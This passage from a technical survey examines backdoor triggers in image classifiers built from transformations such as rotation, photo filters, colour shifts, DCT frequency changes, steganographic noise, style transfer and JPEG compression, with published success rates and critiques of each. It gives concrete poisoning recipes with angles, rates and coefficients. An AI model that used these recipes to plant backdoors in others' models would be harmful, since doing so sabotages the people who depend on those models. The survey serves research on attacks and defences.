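| Stop signs | 0.05% | Real sign | 52.22% | 87.77% | 94.44% | 87.77% |
| All classes | 3% | Digital | 71.96% | 87.87% | 88.87% | 88.30% |
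| All classes | 3% | Real sign | 48.88% | 88.88% | 96.66% | 97.77% |

A poisoning rate of 0.01% is four pictures in about 39,000 in the traffic-sign experiment and one in 10,000 in the face experiment. That one photograph, rotated by 45°, gave an ASR of 100%, apparently measured on ten test pictures. BA on traffic signs stayed within 0.4 points of the clean model's 97.68% throughout the table, except with the 15° trigger at a 3% poisoning rate, where it was 96.72%.

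In the training pictures the background turned with the sign, but outdoors only the sign turned. Given the outdoor result, the networks must have learned mainly from the tilt of the sign itself. However, all the photographs show a stop sign against the same background, so they provide little evidence about other signs, streets or weather.

Wu and colleagues chose rotation over other geometric changes because a sign's tilt stays almost the same as a car approaches it. The sign also grows and drifts across the camera's view, so an attacker could hardly fix its size or position in advance.

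### One angle, or one shift

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) proposed geometric changes as a defence. Flipping or shrinking every picture before classifying it may move or distort the attacker's pattern enough to disable it, and requires no extra data or access to the model. In *BATT* (2022), Xu, Li and colleagues instead used the geometric change as the trigger.

In one attack, the triggers are a counterclockwise rotation of 16° and a shift of 6 pixels to the right, both on images 32 pixels wide. The attacker poisons 5% of the training set, then rotates each remaining image by a random angle between −10° and 10°, or shifts it by up to 3 pixels either way, and keeps its correct label. These negative examples are meant to teach the network to treat only the chosen angle or shift as the trigger.

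| Dataset | Model | BA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 92.26% | 9.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation trigger | 90.35% | 99.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shift trigger | 91.74% | 99.66% |
| GTSRB | Clean | 97.51% | 5.75% |
| GTSRB | Rotation trigger | 97.32% | 99.97% |
| GTSRB | Shift trigger | 96.77% | 99.92% |

The clean model's ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 suggests that the count includes pictures already in the target class.

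Although the poisoning rate is 5%, the attacker also changes the other 95% of the pictures. Someone who supplies the whole dataset could do this, but not someone who contributes a few pictures to a shared collection.

The negative examples also include no rotations between 10° and 16° or beyond 16°, so the network isn't trained to classify pictures rotated by 13° or 20°. Xu and colleagues found that the ASR drops when the angle or shift differs from the chosen one. But they concede that nearby values can still activate the backdoor fairly often, so the design doesn't quite achieve its aim of making only one angle work as the trigger.

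The shift trigger moves a picture 6 pixels to the right, which leaves an empty strip of 6 × 32 = 192 pixels, almost a fifth of the picture. Xu and colleagues do not describe how they filled it. If the strip was black, the network may have learned to detect a wide black strip, which is close to a conventional patch trigger. The negative examples would have taught it only to ignore strips up to 3 pixels wide.

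There is some evidence against such a shortcut for the rotation trigger. Xu and colleagues used an iPhone to photograph real traffic signs at various angles, which should produce images with no artificial corners. The network classified every sign at the trigger angle as "speed limit 30" and every other sign correctly. They do not report how many photographs they took, so the test doesn't establish a success rate. They did not test the shift trigger with a camera. A sign's position in the image depends on the camera or the cropping software, which an attacker in the street does not control.

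### Is a natural-looking change a good trigger?

Rotation and shifting are affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Cameras produce such changes all the time, along with projective changes, the perspective distortions that come from viewing something at an angle. A rotated picture can therefore be identical to a clean picture of the same scene from another viewpoint. Nguyen and Tran concluded that these transformations are unsuitable as triggers, particularly in physical attacks. Xu and colleagues see this similarity to ordinary pictures as an advantage, because a tilted picture looks natural to people and an attacker can tilt a real object.

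The disagreement depends largely on how often the chosen change occurs in ordinary pictures, and a model by Wu and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose the natural tilt of clean pictures follows a bell curve around 0° with a spread (standard deviation) of σ, and the tilt of poisoned pictures follows the same curve around the trigger angle β. With a poisoning rate of ρ, the odds that a picture tilted by x degrees is a poisoned one are

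ρ/(1 − ρ) · exp( β(x − β/2)/σ² )

An ideal classifier would give the target label with the probability that a picture with the observed tilt is poisoned. For illustration, suppose the natural tilt of clean pictures has a standard deviation of σ = 5° and a share ρ = 1% of the training pictures is poisoned. If the trigger angle is 15°, the probability is about 4% at 10°, 48% at 15° and 95% at 20°. About 5% of clean pictures would be tilted by 10° or more in either direction. If the trigger angle is 45°, the probability is practically zero at 10° and practically 100% at 45°.

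This explains why the 15° trigger was much weaker than the others and why a network trained on 15° responded most strongly at 20°. The model also predicts that the attack success rate keeps rising up to 180°, which did not happen. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training images at such extreme angles.

The clearest sign of accidental activation comes from their work on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. They trained a detector to label rotated bottles "person". With a 15° trigger and 5% poisoning, the share of unrotated bottles that the detector still recognised fell from 85.7% to 58.3%. With a 30° trigger, the share was 86.2%. Nguyen and Tran's objection is therefore correct for small rotations, where the backdoor interferes with normal use, which might expose it.

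The objection is much weaker for large rotations, but so is the claim that they look natural. A stop sign is a regular octagon, so rotating it by 45° leaves its outline unchanged and tilts only the lettering. Most drivers would still notice something wrong, but they would be more likely to suspect a loose bolt than an attack on a classifier. Xu and colleagues did not test whether people find their rotated pictures natural. The attacker needs an angle that people will ignore but that is rare enough for the network to distinguish from ordinary tilt. For small pictures, 16° may be close to the lower limit.

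Even a backdoor triggered by a large rotation can be activated by accident. Wu and colleagues' 90° trigger worked at least half the time at any angle between 75° and 110°, so a sign somebody knocked sideways could activate it. The same tolerance helps an attacker who cannot set a sign precisely. *Lilith* (2026) treats this kind of tolerance as a goal. The victim's training data contains one version of a trigger, and the attacker later uses a family of different versions.

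An accidental match with WaNet's 32 random numbers is far less likely. When Nguyen and Tran disturbed the field M by adding a separate random shift at every pixel, their CIFAR-10 network still gave the correct class for 93.55% of pictures. A camera lens bends a picture smoothly, however, and they did not report how the network responds to smooth fields other than M.

Geometric changes can cause errors even in a model with no planted backdoor. In Wu and colleagues' study, an unpoisoned detector missed 49.1% of bottles rotated by 30° and 79.7% of those rotated by 90°. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models for weaknesses resembling the backdoors planted by 20 published attacks, including WaNet, and found 315. Researchers measuring the attack success rate of a geometric trigger should therefore also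 apply the trigger to a clean model, as Xu and colleagues did.

### What happens if the victim rotates the training pictures

Rotation augmentation is a common-sense countermeasure. It turns each picture by a random angle during training and keeps the label, so the network learns to ignore tilt. Wu and colleagues tested it with 1% of the training pictures poisoned and triggers on all traffic-sign classes.

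| Augmentation range | ASR, 15° trigger | ASR, 30° trigger | ASR, 45° trigger | ASR, 90° trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 79.54% | 80.68% | 80.54% |
| −15° to 15° | 1.09% | 59.54% | 82.42% | 82.23% |
| −30° to 30° | 0.69% | 0.98% | 52.05% | 82.28% |
| −45° to 45° | 0.47% | 0.56% | 0.81% | 73.61% |

Augmentation almost eliminated the triggers within its range but did little against those well outside it. On faces, triggers within that range sometimes still worked. With augmentation up to 45°, the 45° trigger still had an attack success rate of 58.40%.

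The zeros in the table are partly misleading because they apply only to the original trigger angle. Augmentation rotates the poisoned pictures as well as the clean ones. With a 30° trigger and augmentation up to 45°, the poisoned pictures end up anywhere between −15° and 75°, and the clean ones between −45° and 45°. Where the two ranges overlap, the clean pictures are far more numerous and the network learns the correct answer. Between 45° and 75°, it trains only on poisoned pictures. This matches the measurements by Wu and colleagues, in which the angles at which the backdoor worked at least half the time moved from 25–45° to 65–80°. For the 90° trigger, the range widened from 75–110° to 60–135°. A defender who tested only the original angle would wrongly conclude that the backdoor with the 30° trigger was gone.

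Rotation augmentation over the full 360 degrees reduced the attack success rate to about zero for all trigger angles. Wu and colleagues warn that this augmentation usually lowers accuracy, especially for traffic signs, where a large rotation can change the meaning. For example, a left-pointing arrow points right after half a turn.

Xu and colleagues did not report testing their 16° trigger against augmentation by the victim. Augmentation with a rotation range of 15° nearly eliminated Wu and colleagues' 15° trigger, so a range of 20° would probably weaken the 16° trigger considerably, although the network might then respond at larger angles.

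WaNet's trigger can still work with some rotation, because Nguyen and Tran trained with random rotation and cropping. Rotating a picture 32 pixels wide by 10° moves its corners by almost four pixels, several times as far as the warp moves any part of the picture. But the rotation turns the whole picture and preserves the small local bends, so a network can learn to ignore the rotation and still respond to the bends.

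## How can colour filters, frequency changes and learned transformations act as triggers?

A colour filter changes a picture's tint or contrast, as a photo app does, without moving its content the way bending or rotating does. A frequency trigger adds or removes fine patterns that run across the whole picture. With a learned transformation, the attacker trains a neural network to make the change, so they don't need to write a formula for it.

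### Photo filters

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested a method of scanning models on a variety of backdoors, including ones triggered by the Instagram filters Nashville and Gotham. Nashville makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, in the style of a 1980s photograph. Gotham makes it black and white, with high contrast and a bluish tone. They applied a filter to 1%, 9% or 50% of the training pictures and report an ASR of 99% with no loss of accuracy. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, also used photo filters as triggers.

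No patch or blend can imitate the Gotham filter. Turning a pixel grey replaces its three colour values with one weighted average, commonly 0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. A strong red of (200, 40, 40) becomes (88, 88, 88), while a light grey of (200, 200, 200) stays the same. Both pixels start with a red value of 200 but end with different ones, whereas a fixed patch or blend would change both red values identically at the same position. The filter is therefore a genuine transformation trigger, like the one-pixel shift.

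Colour filters such as Nashville are simple enough that the scanner in *ABS* can approximate them with a single layer of weights, which combines each pixel with the highest, lowest and average values around it. A defender who finds suitable weights can use them to activate the backdoor. Filters are also popular, so a user who applies Nashville to a photo before uploading it could set off the backdoor by accident.

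### One colour shift for every pixel

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, reduce the filter to its simplest form. They treat each pixel p as three numbers and add the same three numbers t to every pixel:

p′ = p + t

Adding t = (12, −4, 6) to a pixel of (100, 150, 200) gives (112, 146, 206). This changes the tint of the whole picture but leaves every outline where it was. Jiang and colleagues chose a uniform tint because flipping, cropping or shrinking the picture does not remove it.

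Whether this counts as a transformation trigger depends on the colour space, the three numbers used to describe a colour. In red, green and blue, the residual is t for every picture, apart from clipping at 0 and 255, so the trigger is as fixed as SIG's stripes. Jiang and colleagues report most of their results in LUV, which separates lightness from two colour values. LUV values are not proportional to red, green and blue values, so the same shift in LUV changes some colours more than others. For example, raising the lightness by 5 points out of 100 lifts a dark grey of 30 by about 10 units and a light grey of 220 by about 14. The residual therefore varies a little with the picture, although the attacker's secret is still three numbers.

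A large shift looks wrong to people, and a small one is hard for the network to learn. Jiang and colleagues choose the shift t with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate shifts through the space of possible values. The group has 200 candidates, according to *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023). In every round, each candidate keeps part of its previous motion and is pulled towards both the best shift it has found and the best found by any candidate.

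The attacker does not know the victim's model and cannot fully train a classifier for every candidate shift. To score a shift quickly, Jiang and colleagues train a substitute classifier on the poisoned data for a few epochs (passes through the data) and take its loss on the triggered pictures. A low loss means that the shift is easy to learn. They add a penalty if the triggered pictures differ too much from the originals on any of three measures: PSNR, SSIM (which compares local brightness, contrast and structure) and LPIPS (which compares the features that a trained network extracts). A shift within all three limits always ranks above one that exceeds a limit, even if the second is easier to learn.

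These limits stand in for a human judgement of naturalness, and PSNR is a crude substitute. For a shift in red, green and blue, the mean squared error is (t₁² + t₂² + t₃²)/3, which is 65.3 for the example above and gives a PSNR of 30 dB for every picture that avoids clipping. PSNR therefore restricts only the length of t. It gives the same score to a sickly green tint and a warm evening tint of the same length, so only the other two measures can favour one over the other. Jiang and colleagues show that triggered pictures look unrealistic without the limits and plausible with them, but their evidence is a set of example pictures, not a test with viewers.

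With 5% of the training set poisoned, they obtained the following results.

| Dataset | Accuracy without a backdoor | BA | ASR, searched shift | ASR, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05% | 89.77% | 97.55% | 92.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.86% | 65.86% | 96.27% | 83.54% |
| GTSRB | 93.33% | 93.36% | 99.70% | 91.33% |
| ImageNet | 71.67% | 69.11% | 98.16% | 87.09% |

Even a random colour shift works more than 80% of the time, so most of the effect comes from using a shift at all. An exhaustive search over a grid of shifts gave a slightly higher ASR than the swarm on three of the four datasets but took about three times as long. An ordinary photo filter reached 99.14% on CIFAR-10 in the same study, so searching for a shift does not give a higher ASR than using a ready-made filter. The search does help the trigger survive later processing of the picture.

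Lamps, sunsets and a camera's white balance also tint whole pictures, so a backdoor triggered by a tint could activate by accident. This would show up in BA only if the test set contained such pictures. For the same reason, a colour trigger can work on real scenes. *Kaleidoscope* fits a colour filter to the model under attack and reports an ASR above 84% in the physical world, under different lighting and camera angles.

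### Adding a frequency

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns. JPEG compression uses it too. For a block of N by N pixels there are N² patterns, each the product of a horizontal and a vertical cosine wave. The coefficient X(k₁, k₂) gives the strength of the pattern with frequencies k₁ and k₂:

X(k₁, k₂) = Σ Σ x(n₁, n₂) · c(n₁, k₁) · c(n₂, k₂)

c(n, k) = √(2/N) · cos( π(2n + 1)k / 2N )  for k > 0, and 1/√N for k = 0

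The sums run over all the pixels in the block. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe edges and grain. Reversing the transform adds the patterns together and restores the block exactly. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) notes that most of the energy in natural images lies in the low frequencies.

*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduced FTrojan, which adds its trigger to an image's frequency coefficients. FTrojan first converts the picture from red, green and blue to YUV, which keeps brightness in Y and colour in U and V. It then divides the U and V channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, and adds a fixed amount to the coefficients at (15, 15) and (31, 31). The first coefficient controls a pattern that repeats about every four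 pixels, and the second controls one that repeats about every two. Finally, FTrojan reverses the transform and converts the picture back to red, green and blue. The fixed amount is 30 for small pictures and 50 for pictures 224 pixels wide, which contain 49 blocks per channel.

Each coefficient multiplies a pattern that covers the whole block, so changing one coefficient changes nearly every pixel slightly. For N = 32, the factor √(2/N) is 1/4, and no pixel in a pattern exceeds 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding 30 to one coefficient therefore changes no pixel in that channel by more than 30/16, or about 1.9 units. The DCT also preserves the sum of squares, so the squared changes across the 1,024 pixels add up to 30² = 900, and a typical pixel changes by 30/32, or about 0.94. If the same squared change were confined to one pixel, that pixel would change by 30 units, which would be conspicuous.

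This arithmetic can be checked against the published results. In a variant that adds the two patterns directly to red, green and blue, the mean squared error should be 2 × 900/1,024 = 1.76 and the PSNR 45.7 dB. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured 45.7 dB on CIFAR-10. (Their paper prints the factor as 2/√N, which would not give this value.)

The default version with U and V reached an ASR of 99.97% on CIFAR-10, with a BA of 86.05% against 87.12% for a clean model. On the other four datasets, the ASR was between 99.25% and 99.94%. The red-green-blue variant reached only 95.99% on CIFAR-10. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that frequencies are "more messy" in red, green and blue. A simpler explanation is that converting U back to blue roughly doubles any change, so the default version changes the classifier's input more. Its PSNR is therefore lower, at 40.9 dB. They describe the red-green-blue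 variant as the less faithful of the two, but it scored better on CIFAR-10 on all three measures of similarity.

The argument for using U and V is that people notice small changes in colour less than small changes in brightness, which PSNR does not take into account. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) proposes putting more of a trigger's strength into the blue channel, also because of how people see colour.

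The choice of frequency matters more than the choice of channel. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.94% with the pattern at frequency (28, 28), 70.85% at (4, 4) and 13.72% at (8, 8). A classifier can detect an extra 30 units in a coefficient more easily at high frequencies, where natural images have almost no energy, than at low frequencies, where the coefficients are already large. High-frequency changes are also harder for people to see, but blurring and compression remove them first, so FTrojan combines a middle frequency with a high one.

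FTrojan also works with correct labels, although less easily. Wang, Yao and colleagues raised the added amount from 30 to 50 and used an adversarial perturbation to make the target-class pictures harder to recognise. With these changes, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 97.69%, but only 53.33% when they used the middle frequency alone.

Although FTrojan converts images, it is strictly speaking an added pattern rather than a transformation trigger, because adding a fixed amount to a coefficient adds a fixed pattern to the pixels. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that an attacker can compute this pattern once and add it to every picture. SIG is the same kind of trigger. Its stripes are also a wave, but a far stronger and more visible one.

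Adding a constant to the same coefficient is also easy to spot in the frequency spectrum. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) makes this objection to FTrojan and to FIBA, an earlier attack that mixes the low frequencies of two pictures. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) responds by searching for the most effective frequencies and amounts to change them by, while limiting how far the spectrum may change. *3S-Attack* (2025) aims to hide a trigger in the pixels, the spectrum and the picture's meaning at once.

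*Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a low-pass filter as the trigger, which weakens high frequencies instead of adding anything. The filter removes the picture's own fine detail, so the trigger depends on the image. Because blurred photographs are common, the attack needs a "precision mode" in training so that only the chosen degree of filtering activates the backdoor.

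### Hiding a message in the picture

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces ISSBA, an attack designed to add a different residual to every image without controlling the victim's training. It is based on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous.

They train two networks together. An encoder receives a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a picture that looks the same but contains the string. A decoder receives only the altered picture and has to recover the string. The training objective combines four losses:

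2.0 × pixel difference + 1.5 × LPIPS + 0.5 × critic + 1.5 × message error

The first two terms keep the altered picture close to the original, and the critic's loss also discourages visible distortion. The last term rewards correct decoding of the string. Without this term, the encoder could return the picture unchanged.

The attacker then runs 10% of the training pictures through the encoder, always with the same string, and gives them the target label. The victim trains a classifier as usual. The noise differs between triggered pictures, but the message is the same, and the decoder's success is evidence that a network can learn to detect it. The ASR was 99.5% on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on faces. The BA on ImageNet was 85.5%, against 85.8% for a clean model.

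Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether the noise must match the picture by adding the noise made for one test picture to another. The ASR fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but only to 98.1% on faces. The ImageNet classifier had largely learned the link between picture and noise, whereas the face classifier responded to something the noises had in common. Li, Li and colleagues suggest this happened because faces resemble one another.

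Unlike a fixed formula, the encoder gives the attacker a trigger that depends on each image's content, and the attack still only requires changing the training data. However, the encoder takes several hours to train and changes images fairly heavily, with a PSNR of 27.2 dB on ImageNet, far below FTrojan's. The encoder can be reused on other datasets, since one trained on faces gave an ASR of 99.4% on ImageNet. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applies the same encoder-decoder design to models inside phone apps.

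### Training the trigger and the classifier together

ISSBA's encoder knows nothing about the classifier that will have to detect its noise. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, train the two together, which requires control of training. Their trigger is T(x) = x + g(x), where g is a network that produces noise for each picture. A cap ε limits the change to any pixel value. In the report's notation, the two networks have these goals:

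- The classifier minimises 0.5 · L(f(x), y) + 0.5 · L(f(T(x)), c(y)).
- The generator minimises L(f(T(x)), c(y)), with no value of g(x) larger than ε.

L is the cross-entropy loss. Both networks are trained so that the triggered pictures receive the attacker's label, so they cooperate. As the classifier becomes sensitive to the generator's noise, the generator learns to produce the noise that affects the classifier most. Doan and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, but in that case one network is trained to fool the other.

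Training was unstable when the generator and the classifier each adjusted immediately to the other's latest change. Doan and colleagues therefore train the classifier on triggered pictures from a generator that they replace only once per epoch. After 50 epochs, they freeze the generator and train only the classifier.

They set ε to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 units out of 255. The all-to-one ASR rounded to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), and BA on CIFAR-10 was 94%. Colour rounding with d = 7 also changes values by at most one unit, but BppAttack's ASR dropped at that setting. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that joint training can make a classifier respond reliably to changes that a fixed formula could hardly exploit.

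A change this small may not fully survive being saved as an ordinary image file. Such files store whole numbers, so they can keep only changes of −1, 0 or +1 from this generator, and anything below half a unit disappears. Doan and colleagues do not state whether they rounded the pictures before testing them. Also, neither objective rewards noise that differs between pictures, so g could in principle learn to produce nearly the same noise for all of them.

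### Borrowing the look of a sunset

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents DFST, an attack that makes large changes to a picture that look like a natural property of the scene. Its trigger generator is a CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style to another without matched pairs. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 250 photographs of sunsets and a sample of the classifier's training pictures. One generator learns to turn ordinary pictures into sunset pictures, and another learns the reverse. Two further networks score how real the results look. A picture must also match the original after passing through both generators, which discourages the first generator from changing the picture's content, such as by replacing a car with a beach.

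The attacker applies the sunset generator to some training pictures, gives them the target label and trains the classifier. After this step, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 97.8% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 99.0% on ImageNet. It was lower on two face classifiers, at 85.2% and 92.0%. Each figure comes from 200 test pictures.

However, Cheng and colleagues found that a plain filter that made pictures purplish also activated the backdoor. The sunset pictures all had a purplish tint, and the classifier had reduced its loss by learning that tint rather than what a sunset looks like. This turned a complicated trigger into a simple colour filter, which the scanner in *ABS* could detect.

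Their remedy, detoxification, works in rounds. They look for neurons (the network's internal units) that respond much more strongly to triggered pictures than to the same pictures without the trigger. They then train another network, the feature injector, to alter clean pictures so that these neurons respond strongly, the other neurons barely change, the picture stays similar and the classifier gives the target label. The injector thus rediscovers the shortcut. Cheng and colleagues add its pictures to the training set with their correct labels and retrain the classifier, which can no longer rely on the purple tint and has to learn another sign of the trigger. The rounds continue until the injector fails to find a simple shortcut. In the example pictures, the first two rounds mostly removed colour filters, and the third uncovered something subtler. The number of strongly affected neurons also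 fell from round to round.

The trigger is hard to reproduce with a simple formula, and the attacker can make it more complex by using larger networks. It changes the images enough that clean CIFAR-10 classifiers recognised only 55% to 61% of the sunset pictures, compared with over 91% of ordinary ones. They recognised even fewer of the Instagram-filtered pictures, at 30% to 35%.

The table compares these triggers with the ones based on rounding, warping and rotation. The last column describes each attack as published.

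| Trigger | Operation | Does the residual depend on the image? | Second network? | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | Rounds colour values to fewer levels | Yes | No | Training |
| Warping (WaNet) | Bends the picture with one fixed field | Yes | No | Training |
| Rotation | Turns the picture by a chosen angle | Yes | No | Data only |
| Photo filter | Changes tint and contrast | Yes | No | Data only |
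| Colour shift (Color Backdoor) | Adds the same three numbers to every pixel | Not in the chosen colour space; slightly in red, green and blue if that space is LUV | Only to choose the shift | Data only |
| Added frequencies (FTrojan) | Raises two DCT coefficients in each block | No, apart from rounding and clipping | No | Data only |
| Hidden message (ISSBA) | Encodes a string as noise | Yes, but the face classifier hardly needed it to | Yes, an encoder trained with a decoder | Data only |
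| Jointly trained noise (LIRA) | Adds noise within a very small cap | Yes, though nothing in training requires it | Yes, a generator trained with the classifier | Training |
| Style transfer (DFST) | Gives the picture the look of a sunset | Yes | Yes, a CycleGAN and a feature injector | Training |

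## How does compression act as a trigger, and what does it do to other triggers?

Compression software shrinks image files by throwing away detail that people are unlikely to notice. An attacker can use this as a trigger, because a compressed picture looks like the original but has slightly different pixel values almost everywhere. Most pictures are also compressed in ordinary use, for example when a phone saves them or a website stores them. This can set off a compression trigger by accident, or wipe out faint triggers of other kinds.

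### How JPEG discards detail

The best-known method is JPEG, set out in ITU's *Digital compression and coding of continuous-tone still images* (1992), a standard from the United Nations' telecommunications agency. JPEG software usually converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which gives 64 coefficients per block. It then rounds each coefficient X to a multiple of a step q:

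X′ = round(X/q) · q

This is the same kind of rounding as colour quantisation, applied to frequencies instead of pixel values. With a step of 20, a coefficient of 47 becomes 40 and one of 7 becomes 0. A table gives the step for each pattern, and the steps are generally small for low frequencies and large for high ones. Most high-frequency coefficients are already small, so they become zero, and a file can store a long run of zeros in very little space.

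The standard doesn't prescribe a table, so most programs have a built-in one and a quality setting that scales it. In the usual tables, the largest steps at quality 50 are 121 for brightness and 99 for colour. At quality 90, they are about 24 and 20. Many programs also halve the resolution of the two colour channels before the transform, because people see fine colour detail poorly.

Compression is a transformation trigger because the change it makes depends on the image. A plain wall hardly changes, while fur or grass loses some of its fine texture. At low quality, the edges of the compression blocks also become visible.

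### Using "save as" as an attack

In *Everyone Can Attack*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) defined T(x) as the compressed version of x. The attacker compresses some of the training images, gives them the target label and leaves the rest uncompressed. The victim then trains a model on this data. The title refers to how little skill the attack takes, since any image program can save a file as JPEG.

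They used JPEG at about quality 75 by default and poisoned 5% or 1% of the training set, with the following ASRs.

| Dataset | All-to-one, 5% poisoned | All-to-one, 1% poisoned | All-to-all, 5% poisoned | All-to-all, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 88% | 95% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 81% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 99% | 91% | 73% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 76% | 74% |

Stronger compression makes the trigger easier to learn. With only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (about 50 images), the ASR was close to 100% at quality 30 and lower at higher qualities. The attack also worked when the poisoned images kept their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, compressing 10% of the target class at quality 30 gave an ASR of nearly 100%. On GTSRB, the attacker had to compress half of the target class at quality 20 to get a similar result.

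A network trained on one format sometimes responded to another. Yang and colleagues trained networks on WEBP, a newer format from Google, and tested them on JPEG pictures. The all-to-one ASR was 86% to 100%. When they trained on JPEG and tested on WEBP, it was 97% on GTSRB but only 41% to 43% on the other three datasets. They suggest that WEBP leaves fainter traces, so a network that can detect those will also detect JPEG's coarser ones.

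The attack depends on ordinary pictures being uncompressed, which is true of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but rare outside research. If the owner of a poisoned classifier tested it on JPEG photographs, it would give many of them the target label, and the backdoor would be obvious within minutes. The high benign accuracy in the experiments (96% on CIFAR-10, for instance) doesn't reflect this problem, because the clean test pictures were uncompressed too.

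CelebA looks like an exception. Its photographs are already JPEG files, so the attacker compressed them a second time, and the ASR was still 100%. This may mean that a network can tell pictures compressed once from pictures compressed twice. But if Yang and colleagues shrank the photographs before compressing them again, the shrinking would have removed most traces of the original compression, leaving the clean pictures close to uncompressed.

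### What "conditional" means

Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, wanted a "conditional" backdoor, meaning one that activates whenever someone has compressed the picture with JPEG, at any quality. The attacker doesn't have to prepare a special picture, and a user who compresses a photo for an unrelated reason also activates the backdoor.

This is a training-control attack. Duan and colleagues build the JPEG steps into the training process and treat the step sizes in the tables as adjustable numbers, alongside the classifier's parameters. Both are trained to lower one loss:

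L = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(B(x)), y_t)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, B(x) is the image compressed with the current tables, and y_t is the target class. A tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so training gets no signal about which way to move the quantization step. The method therefore replaces rounding with a smooth, staircase-shaped curve.

The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.95% on MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA for images compressed with the trained tables. The more important test used ordinary JPEG at qualities from 10 to 90. The ASR was above 97.5% at quality 90, where compression alters the image least, and above 99% at every other quality tested.

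To see whether training the tables mattered, Duan and colleagues also trained a GTSRB network with fixed tables, the standard ones for quality 90. Its ASR was 99.99% on pictures compressed with those tables, but it responded much less reliably to other qualities. Widening the allowed range of steps from 2–15 to 2–75 lowered the average ASR on ordinary JPEG pictures from 99.67% to 82.03%.

They conclude that the network learns "the JPEG compression behavior" and not the artefacts it leaves in the pixels. That can't be literally right, because a classifier receives only pixels. More plausibly, training with changing tables teaches the network to use traces common to many JPEG settings, while training with one fixed table lets it rely on traces peculiar to that table.

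These traces seem to be specific to JPEG. Duan and colleagues also tried JPEG 2000 (a later format that uses a different transform), colour quantisation and random noise. All three gave the same ASR on each dataset: 9.84% on MNIST, 0.55% on GTSRB and 28.08% on CelebA. The MNIST figure is about what would be expected from a trigger with no effect when the count includes images from the target class. The CelebA figure is probably also a baseline, because the eight face classes differ in size.

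Duan and colleagues admit that ordinary users could activate the backdoor by accident and so expose it before deployment. They propose combining compression with a secret pattern, so that neither activates the backdoor alone. This would make accidental activation unlikely, but the attacker would again need to prepare the picture.

### Compressing a picture that carries another trigger

Compression can also damage triggers that have nothing to do with it. The damage depends on when the compression happens, so a trigger can survive at one stage and fail at another. If images are compressed at test time, the network has already learned the intact trigger but receives a damaged copy. If they are compressed before training, the trigger may be too damaged for the network to learn. Compressed images can also be used for fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new data. In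 that case the backdoor is already in the parameters, and the further training may or may not remove it.

Most of the early evidence is about compression applied at test time. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* that compressing triggered images reduced the attack success rate of common backdoors to below 10%. An attacker who controls training can prepare the network for compression, and their own attack, which does this, kept its success rate above 97%.

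JPEG compression weakens some triggers much more than others. *LADDER* (2024) compares several on CIFAR-10. Compression at quality 90 cut FTrojan's attack success rate (ASR) from 99.82% to 9.36%, about chance level. The ASR of BadNets' coloured patch fell only from 98.78% to 97.85%, and was still 92.59% at quality 50. The low-frequency attack FIBA kept an ASR of 82.18% at quality 90.

FTrojan's collapse at such a mild setting makes sense because its two patterns sit in the colour channels and repeat about every two and every four pixels. If the software halves the colour resolution, it averages each 2-by-2 group of pixels, which nearly cancels the finer pattern and almost halves the coarser one. The coarser pattern then contributes only about 4 units to the coefficients of each block. With a step of 20, a coefficient that moves from 0 to 4 rounds back to 0. The patch has strong edges and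 solid areas, so its coefficients are far too large to round to 0.

Duan and colleagues found the same ordering on GTSRB and CelebA, where JPEG compression weakened WaNet, BppAttack and FTrojan more than it weakened a visible patch. On MNIST, compression made little difference to any of these triggers, which the team attributed to the digits having little fine detail. *Checkerboard* (2026) compares fine and coarse triggers more directly, because it tests both versions of the same kind of pattern. Strong compression suppressed the fine pattern, while the coarse one held up better. Deleting the high-frequency coefficients also suppressed the fine pattern.

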